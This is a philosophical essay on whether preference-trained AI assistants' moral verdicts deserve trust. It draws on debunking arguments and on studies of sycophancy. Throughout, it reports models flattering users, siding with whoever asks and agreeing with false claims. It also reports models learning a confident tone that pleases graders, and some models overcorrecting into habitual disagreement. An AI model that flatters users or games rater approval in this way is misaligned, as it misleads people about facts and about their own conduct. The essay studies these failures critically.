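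A more careful theory, proposed by the philosopher Roderick Firth in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), holds that to call an act right is to say, roughly, that any ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine how everyone affected would feel, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise a normal human being. Richard Brandt objected soon afterwards that two observers who met all these conditions might still react differently.

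Raters fall short of this standard in several ways. A rater who reads the woman's question does not know whether her mother waits at the door at midnight, and learns about the brother only through his sister. The replies may not help, since Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies were less likely to consider the other person's perspective. Chatbot Arena voters are often not impartial, and the HH-RLHF instruction to choose as if one had written the request calls for partiality. So even if an ideal form of approval makes verdicts right, actual approval is at best evidence that they are right. How good the evidence is remains an empirical question, and developers could improve it by giving raters more facts, more time and both sides of a dispute.

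Street's theory depends on attitudes in a different way. In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), she argues that a judgment about what a person has reason to do is true if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. On this view, the woman's own values have authority over her, and raters' opinions have no special authority. But an assistant that simply agrees with her leaves out the scrutiny. She may think that the evening lie is fine and also believe that nobody else should decide what her mother is allowed to know. If so, endorsing her opinion does not help her find out what her own values imply.

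An assistant would need to know her values to help with this, so Street's view gives some reason to provide a model with information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested what models do with such information by giving 14 of them the same kind of tempting messages, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user. A matching profile placed directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

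The profiles and messages were synthetic, and the 14 models have newer successors, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is unknown. But the messages were written to call for correction or at least some resistance, and many contained falsehoods. Even if moral truth depends on a person's values, a false claim about dementia is still false when the user is a devout nurse from Ohio. The models seem to have used the profiles more to fit their answers to the user than to reason from the user's values.

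### Praise and praiseworthiness

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith distinguishes the love of praise from the love of praiseworthiness. People want praise, but they also want to be "the natural and proper object of praise", even if nobody praises them. He thought a sensible person takes no satisfaction in praise that rests on a mistake. For example, he says a woman who paints her face should take little pride in compliments on her complexion.

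Preference training applies no such discount. A reply that wins because the rater mistook flattery for fairness, as many of Cheng and colleagues' participants did, counts as much as one that wins by being fair. By Shapira and colleagues' theorem, optimisation makes a feature more common when it goes with high reward. The reason for the reward makes no difference. So training produces praiseworthy verdicts only to the extent that raters can recognise them.

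Smith also noticed that praise matters more in some subjects than in others. Mathematicians can be sure of their discoveries and often care little about how the public receives them, while poets are anxious for approval because they can't be sure how good their work is. Moral verdicts are more like poems in this respect. A developer can train a model on arithmetic with a program that checks the answers, but there is no such program for the siblings' quarrel, so the developer has to rely on someone's judgment.

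Smith didn't think the poet's need for approval was foolish. When we are unsure of our own merit, the good opinion of others gives us some reason to think we have it. That reason is stronger when they understand the matter and have no interest in pleasing us or themselves. Smith's final standard was the judgment of an impartial spectator, a clear precursor of Firth's ideal observer.

### The third-factor reply

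Philosophers who believe in independent moral truths have replied to Street's evolutionary argument in a way that also applies to raters. In David Enoch's 2010 version, natural selection favoured moral beliefs that helped people survive and reproduce. If survival is generally good, beliefs selected for promoting it will often be true, even though selection never responded to moral truth as such. The goodness of survival is a third factor that connects the beliefs to the truth.

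In the case of preference training, the reply is that whatever makes raters approve of a verdict may also tend to make it right. Raters like replies that relieve distress, notice what the user cares about and avoid needless harshness. Relieving distress is also often a reason to act. If a rater prefers the reply that permits the evening lie because the lie spares an old woman grief, then the same fact explains both the rater's approval and the rightness of the verdict, if it is right. Street objects to the evolutionary version that its moral premise, the goodness of survival, comes from the very beliefs under suspicion. This objection has less force here, because someone who doubts only the verdicts of assistants can still rely on her own belief that grief is bad.

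Whether the reply succeeds depends on which third factor is at work. One candidate is relieving the suffering of everyone affected, which is closely connected to what is right. Another is relieving the discomfort of the person asking, which is connected to what is right only when that person's interests coincide with other people's. In the case of the lie they largely do, since the lie spares both mother and daughter a painful evening. In the siblings' quarrel they conflict, because an assistant that comforts the brother by clearing him of blame does so at his sister's expense. A rater who approves of whatever comforts the writer will approve of the wrong answer whenever the writer is at fault. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on imagined quarrels suggest that many people respond in this way.

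If a third factor ties approval to the truth, raters should favour the more validating answer more often when the user's claim is valid than when it is invalid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues publish enough data for a rough test of this on the factual claims that American participants in Community Alignment judged. Excluding ties, the more validating answer won 59% of comparisons when the claim was valid and 60% when it was invalid. These rates, s and t in the earlier formula, are practically equal, so in this group a preference for validation did not indicate whether the user was right. The test uses only about 280 questions with valid claims and 125 with invalid ones, and it is limited to factual claims because there were too few invalid moral claims to report.

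Other figures fit the third-factor reply better. When Chatbot Arena users seemed open to criticism, they preferred the more validating answer if their claim was valid (by a margin of 13.4%) and slightly preferred the less validating one if it was invalid (by 3.5%). Open-minded users may be closer to Firth's observer, or at least less invested in hearing that they are right. The preferred response in Chatbot Arena was also 4.1 points less likely than its rival to challenge a valid claim, but it was 2.0 points more likely to agree when it should not have. Raters who tracked the truth would penalise both mistakes, whereas these raters penalised the first and mildly rewarded the second.

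So the reply partly works. Approval is some evidence of what is right, especially when the rater has no stake in the answer, can check the facts and is willing to hear criticism. It is weak evidence, and may even point the wrong way, when a person judges a verdict on her own conduct. Premise 2 is false as a general claim about evaluators, but something close to it may well be true of people rating answers about their own quarrels.

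### Perceived moral expertise

Someone might try to settle the matter by asking people to rate the models' moral advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) did this, comparing GPT-4o's advice with that of *The Ethicist*, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. American participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

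The result is about perceived expertise, and it would be a mistake to read it as evidence of actual expertise. Participants' ratings of how correct advice is are also a form of approval. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated replies that wrongly took their side higher for quality and integrity. The raters in Dillion and colleagues' study were not judging advice about their own lives, which removes one source of bias, but they could still have been impressed by fluency, warmth or an air of balance. Preference training pushes models toward whatever impresses raters. Similarly, if a school trained its pupils to please a particular examiner, high marks from that examiner would be weak evidence that they had learned the subject.

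The same problem affects any study in which people rate a model's moral answers by how good they seem. A more informative study would change one relevant fact of a case, as in the two versions of the evening lie discussed earlier, and show disinterested raters the same pair of replies for each version. If they preferred the same warm reply in both versions, their approval would not be responding to that fact.

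## Does the argument prove too much, and which verdicts escape it?

People also learn much of their morality through approval. Parents praise a child who shares and scold one who hits, and teachers and friends do the same. Few adults could say which of their moral views they would still hold without that approval. If a history of approval discredits an assistant's verdicts, it seems to discredit everyone's, including those of the person making the argument.

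### Moral education by approval

Evolutionary debunking arguments face the same problem. Greene asks whether people can comfortably ignore distant strangers in need after learning that only an accident of evolution leaves them unmoved by such strangers. Kahane answers that evolution also explains why people care about anyone at all. Caring about everyone and caring about no one are then both consistent responses to Greene's discovery, and an egoist could use his argument against helping anybody. Evolution explains self-interest too, so the same argument also undermines egoism. According to *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2019), Kahane, Regina Rini, Folke Tersman and Katia Vavova all doubt for this reason that such an argument can discredit some moral beliefs without discrediting the rest.

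The woman whose mother has dementia could make Greene's mistake. She might dismiss the assistant's view that her evening lie is harmless on the grounds that raters like gentle answers, and return to her own view that it is wrong. But she may hold that view because her grandmother praised her whenever she owned up to something, in which case approval shaped her verdict too.

Kahane considers one way to avoid sliding into scepticism. If evolution influenced some beliefs more than others, and people can roughly gauge how much, they should lower their confidence in proportion. The earlier example with invented numbers works the same way for approval, since the discount depends on how often raters are right and how often the model sides with the user. Discounting human moral judgments on the same terms is not absurd. The grandmother's praise was a poor guide if she praised whatever kept the house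 quiet, and a better one if she praised honesty even when it embarrassed her. Kahane thinks debunkers usually underestimate how far the influence on their own beliefs extends, so the discount on human judgment may be bigger than they expect.

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, offers a test for when a belief's history is a reason to doubt it. Her opening example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a certain distinction in the philosophy of language, while Harvard students who had heard the same arguments tended to reject it. This disturbed him, since having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound. But every belief has some irrelevant influence in its past, so if all such influences undermined the beliefs they shaped, nobody could rationally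 believe anything.

In her own example, you watch a short video, then read data on pet therapy for elderly patients and find them convincing. Afterwards the experimenters write that the video contained subliminal cues that made half the participants find the data compelling, and that they can't tell which half you were in. You can't dismiss this by replying that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you were therefore lucky. The experimenters might conceivably have been primed at some point too, but they have no such worry, because nothing has made that likely in their case.

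Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. "Independent" means that the reason doesn't rest on the belief itself or the arguments for it. She rejects the stricter rule that people must revise a belief unless they have independent reason to think they are reliable. Nobody could satisfy that rule for all their beliefs at once, because they would have no beliefs left with which to judge their own reliability.

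Most people's moral upbringing passes Vavova's test. Knowing that her grandmother praised honesty gives a woman no particular reason to think she is wrong about honesty. Some human beliefs fail the test, and they should. If the woman learned that the children next door had equally sensible grandparents but grew up to think that lying to the sick is kind, she would be in Cohen's position, and Vavova thinks Cohen should lose confidence, given how he describes his own case.

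The user of an assistant is closer to the person who got the experimenters' letter. The models that Li and colleagues tested criticized a narrator's conduct but withheld many of those criticisms from users who had done the same thing. That is good reason to suspect error when an assistant clears the person asking, whether or not we think that person behaved well. Unlike the letter, the finding also lets the user infer that the error is probably in their favor. The argument from approval can therefore avoid discrediting most human moral beliefs without special pleading, as long as it relies on measured failures and not merely on approval having played a part.

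Users often have no measurements for the assistant they are using. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses grey cases, in which learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi thinks the worry still gives the person a practical reason to address it. For the brother, that might mean sending the story again as if it were about a stranger.

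A related objection is that no influence is both large enough and bad enough to support a sweeping debunking argument. According to *Defending Moral Judgment*, framing effects are plainly a defect but are too small to discredit many moral beliefs, whereas quick emotional responses shape a great many beliefs but aren't bad guides across the board. Approval as a whole fits this pattern, because it influences models widely but raters partly reward what is right. Siding with the user is plainly a defect, but its average effect on general dilemmas was small in tests by Tennant and colleagues. Its effect on verdicts about the user's own conduct, though, is neither harmless nor small. The objection therefore greatly weakens the claim that all of a model's moral verdicts are worthless, but does little to weaken the claim that its agreement with users is untrustworthy.

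### The debunker's own moral judgments

A debunker has to know something about morality to show that a process is bad at finding moral truth. Yeo (2020) explains in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments* that this can lead to a regress, because the debunker's own moral judgments need checking too, and checking them takes more moral judgments. Rini set out the challenge in 2016. She compared the debunker to someone testing whether a cat can recognise spiders. The tester has to rely on her own ability to tell a spider from a ball of dust.

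Yeo discusses a study by Liao and colleagues (2012) on a version of the trolley problem in which the side track loops back to the main one. People judged the case differently depending on which other cases they had seen before it. A debunker could say that judgments don't track moral truth if they change with the order of presentation when nobody has learned anything new. Rini asks how the debunker knows that moral truth doesn't change with the order. She answers that people generalise from particular judgments, since nobody would accept that an act is wrong when they read about it first and permissible when they read about it second. If those judgments resemble the ones under attack, they come under suspicion as well, and the debunker has to establish where they came from. The same demand then applies to whatever the debunker uses to establish that.

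Yeo replies that some debunkers avoid moral premises by attacking a person's grasp of ordinary facts, and this reply carries over to preference training. For instance, sympathy is a poor detector of pain, because people attribute less pain to outsiders and feel sorry for robots, so moral judgments that depend on sympathy inherit its mistakes. The preference model behind Claude 2 had the same type of defect, since it usually scored flattering replies above bare corrections. Where a moral verdict depends on a fact, such as whether people with dementia remember bad news, anyone can show without making a moral judgment that the reward favoured the wrong answer.

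The other reply is that the debunker may need only a formal principle. Yeo suggests that the moral features of a case can't change unless its non-moral features do. Rini doubts that claims about order are true just because of what "moral" means, and points out that some pairs of "what if" statements seem true together in one order but not in the other. Still, the tests for moral sycophancy need only the earlier point that one act can't be both wrong and not wrong. The regress depends on the debunker's principle resembling the verdicts in doubt. This one bears little resemblance to them, and the user can accept it without any view about lying, dementia or family loyalty.

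The regress is a bigger problem for the broad version of the argument. To say that raters favour the wrong moral answer 40% of the time, someone has to know the right answers, and her moral views were also shaped by her history. A debunker who made this claim but exempted her own views from the argument would be doing what Rini objects to. The regress still wouldn't make the assistant trustworthy, because if nobody can certify any set of moral judgments, nobody can certify the assistant's.

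### A lucky origin

Ronald Dworkin held that the origin of a belief doesn't matter, only whether the person has good reasons for it. If her upbringing happened to lead her to a well-supported view, she can count that as luck. Vavova thinks this goes too far, because someone who learned that a hypnotist had planted her belief about the capital of Maine could then ignore the discovery. A person who relies on a verdict alone has no other reason to believe it once its source becomes doubtful.

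Dworkin is right, though, that an argument about a verdict's origins can't show that the verdict is false. Such an argument can also apply to both sides of a dispute, since, as Kahane notes, people on each side may hold their views for off-track reasons. If the assistant clears the brother because he was the one who asked, and the aunt blames him because her relatives do, discrediting both verdicts doesn't settle whether he was at fault.

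The natural response is to judge the verdict by the reasons for it rather than by who gave it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish two ways of taking advice. When a physicist tells us that there are more than four phases of matter, we believe her because she seems to know. When a friend points out that a heavy mountain bike is a bad choice for five flat miles to work, we can see for ourselves that he is right, whatever he knows about bicycles. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the assistant cared about the truth, as long as the user weighs its reasons by her own judgment.

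This only helps where there are reasons to weigh. If the assistant tells the woman that deceiving her mother is wrong in itself and gives no further reason, she can't check the verdict, and it is only as reliable as the assistant.

### Do people weigh the reasons?

Landes and colleagues ran three studies on whether people do this, using everyday choices between self-interest and helping others. Their introduction gives the examples of offering a partner the last slice of pizza and picking up litter in a park. In the first study, participants read advice written by a language model, which some believed came from a human philosopher. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but the advice changed their answers just as much when they thought it came from a model.

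In the second study, participants first used a working model that the researchers had set up to give either sensible advice or inappropriate, rambling advice. Neither the quality of this advice nor how trustworthy participants found the model affected how much its later advice persuaded them. In the third study, the model gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, and absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive.

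Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each response separately and defer to it if it seems good enough. This counts against the idea that reasons protect users. People who ignore an adviser's record can't apply the discount that the argument from approval recommends, and if a recommendation sways people just as much without reasons, they aren't using the reasons to check it.

Participants in the third study, however, may have been thinking for themselves rather than deferring. The reasons to pick up litter are obvious, and a bare recommendation may have prompted participants to supply them. The brother's case is less obvious, so reasons might matter more there. The second study is also hard to explain as simple deference, because people who defer to an adviser usually care whether he has just talked nonsense. Whichever explanation is right, participants do not seem to have used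 the written reasons as a careful critic would.

True reasons can still mislead even a careful critic. Suppose the assistant clears the brother on the grounds that he was exhausted, that his mother has a right to know about her own husband, and that years of lying damage a family. He can confirm all of this, but the assistant has left out that she wept, forgot, and asked again half an hour later. By checking each reason, he can learn whether it is true but not whether the list is complete. He is more likely to find the omission if he asks for the strongest case against what he did.

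### Reasons that don't drive the choice

A model's reasons may also have little to do with how it reached its verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, published in March 2026, compared models' reasons with their verdicts. The researchers gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. They sorted the models' justifications into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development.

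Across all the models, justification and choice were fairly closely associated (Cramér's V was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, argued from universal principles and then chose an action that the researchers considered typical of a lower stage. This mismatch was smallest in large models trained for step-by-step reasoning.

The result needs some caution because Kohlberg assigned stages to people's reasons, not their choices. A person at any stage could decide for or against stealing the drug. So the researchers had to judge which choices counted as "stage 3", and some of the mismatch could come from those judgments. The safer conclusion is that a user can learn very little from a model's moral vocabulary, since nearly all the models used the same vocabulary for every dilemma. If the assistant mentions human dignity when it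 blames the brother, he should not take that as a sign that it has thought hard about him.

Researchers have only recently begun to look at reasons. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one scored the verdicts, 52 compared them with supposedly correct answers, and 33 asked for justifications. Only three tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information. Snoswell and colleagues want evaluators to judge the quality of a model's reasoning, partly because reasonable people disagree about many verdicts. They also note that almost all the tests present cases with the morally relevant facts already picked out. Users also pick out the facts, and they choose the ones that suit them. The brother would get more help from an assistant that asked how his mother had reacted than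 from one that argued well from the facts he had chosen.

### Rewarding better arguments

Developers might hope to get better verdicts by rewarding better arguments. *Consistency Is Not Validity*, mentioned earlier, tested this on a small Gemma model from Google DeepMind. The researchers took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that in each, a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, arguing from an assigned ethical theory, and then judged every pair in both orders.

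The model was not a hopeless judge of arguments. On a separate set of arguments that people had rated, it gave the same answer in both orders for about two-thirds of pairs, and in those it chose the one people preferred 78.5% of the time. Training on its judgments had these effects:

| | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four chosen examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
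| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Clears both parties to a quarrel | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

The trained model also used words like "must" and "should" far more often. The drop on fables is small but probably real, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 4.8 points. The results in the last column are no more reassuring. Four well-chosen examples improved stability more than the training did and reduced moral sycophancy, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases.

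This result comes from one small model trained on a few hundred prompts, and a larger one might learn more from the same method. But rewards select for whatever scores well, and here that included a firm tone, which made arguments look better to the judge. A user who treats confident, well-organised reasons as evidence of a sound verdict would have trusted this model more after training, even though its verdicts were no better.

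### Written principles and training against sycophancy

Some developers replace raters with an AI grader and a list of principles. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* treats this as the same incentive in another form, because the model is still rewarded for answers judged ethically appropriate. The debunker then has to find fault with the principles or with how the grader applies them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests with grading rubrics suggest that even an attractive stated value can be applied badly.

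In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that training on the document influences whether Claude endorses it, and so does not treat Claude's endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right. The same reasoning applies to a verdict that merely repeats a principle from the constitution. But written principles have an advantage over raters' unexplained preferences, because anyone can read the principles and object. If an assistant tells the brother that he should have considered his mother's wellbeing before his own relief, and that verdict follows from a published principle, he can ask whether the principle is a good one.

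A model might not follow a written rule against flattery. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, the assistant should not change its stance just to agree with the user. That rule was in place by February 2025, two months before the GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw.

Putting such a rule directly into the prompt can even make things worse. *SWAY* repeated its nudging test on yes-or-no debate questions, with and without an instruction not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise affect the answer. The instruction made Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus somewhat less sycophantic but did not fix the problem completely, and it made Llama 4 Scout agree with users more. Claude Haiku and Claude Opus could also overcorrect, disagreeing with the user more than they would have without the instruction. The instruction helped least when the user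 sounded certain, which is when the models were most inclined to agree.

A longer prompt with ten worked examples worked better. In each example, the model identified what the user was suggesting, considered what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and then answered from general knowledge. Llama's score for nudges of medium confidence fell from 0.97 to 0.07. The method also reduced sycophancy for most models on moral disputes from Reddit. Claude Sonnet still responded to actual evidence for or against a claim, so the prompt had not simply made it ignore what it was told.

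Claude Haiku overshot with the longer prompt as well. When users sounded certain, it scored −0.37 on a logarithmic scale, which means it answered "yes" only 42% as often when the user leaned toward yes as when the user leaned toward no. *SWAY* warns that developers who train on a sycophancy score may get models that disagree or hedge by habit.

Overshooting matters for the argument from approval, because it reverses the advice about which verdicts to discount. Take the invented model from earlier, which is right 72.5% of the time when the user's opinion plays no part. Suppose that training against sycophancy makes it take the side opposite the user's a quarter of the time, and answer normally otherwise. When the user is wrong, it opposes her with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.725 = 0.794. When she is right, it opposes her with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.275 = 0.456. If she began with even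 odds, her confidence in an opposing verdict should be

0.794 / (0.794 + 0.456) = 0.635

This model's agreement is now stronger evidence than its criticism, at 72.5%. A user who has read about flattering chatbots and trusts only their criticism would be making a mistake with this model. She would need to know which way her assistant errs, and last year's test may no longer be accurate because companies often change their models.

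### The verdicts that keep most weight

If an assistant still leans toward its users, its verdicts against them keep the most weight, but only when those verdicts are unwelcome. A verdict can contradict what the user wrote and still be welcome. Suppose the woman tells the assistant that she is a terrible daughter and that the evening lie was unforgivable. If it disagrees, it contradicts her but tells her what she was hoping to hear.

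A welcome verdict can regain its weight as evidence if the model gives the same verdict when the other party asks. Suppose the sister consults the earlier version of the invented model, which sides with the speaker half the time, and it tells her that her brother was wrong. Because she already thinks so, her confidence should rise only from 50% to 57.5%. If the brother then sends the same facts from his side and the model blames him too, siding with the speaker can't explain that answer, and her confidence should rise to 72.5%. The brother, who got the unwelcome verdict, learns nothing more from his sister's result. Changing the order of the facts or the labels on the options is also worth doing because it catches errors unrelated to pleasing anyone.

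No amount of rephrasing will take either sibling above 72.5%, and asking several companies' assistants may not help much either. Derek Parfit, whom Kahane quotes, argues that if evolution would have given everyone an attitude even if it were unjustified, the fact that everyone has it is no reason to think it is justified. Similarly, assistants trained on similar text and similar raters' preferences could agree with one another even if their verdicts were unjustified.

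Only reasons that a critic can check can give a verdict more weight than the model's own reliability gives it. Suppose the assistant blames the brother for telling his mother the news, because she can't retain it and will grieve afresh each time. He can watch what happens the next evening, or ask a nurse who has seen it in other patients. If she does remember, the reason fails, however consistently the assistant repeated its verdict. If she doesn't, that fact counts against telling her again, regardless of how the assistant was trained. He still has to decide whether sparing her that grief matters more than being honest with her, and for that he has to rely on his own judgment and on people he trusts.
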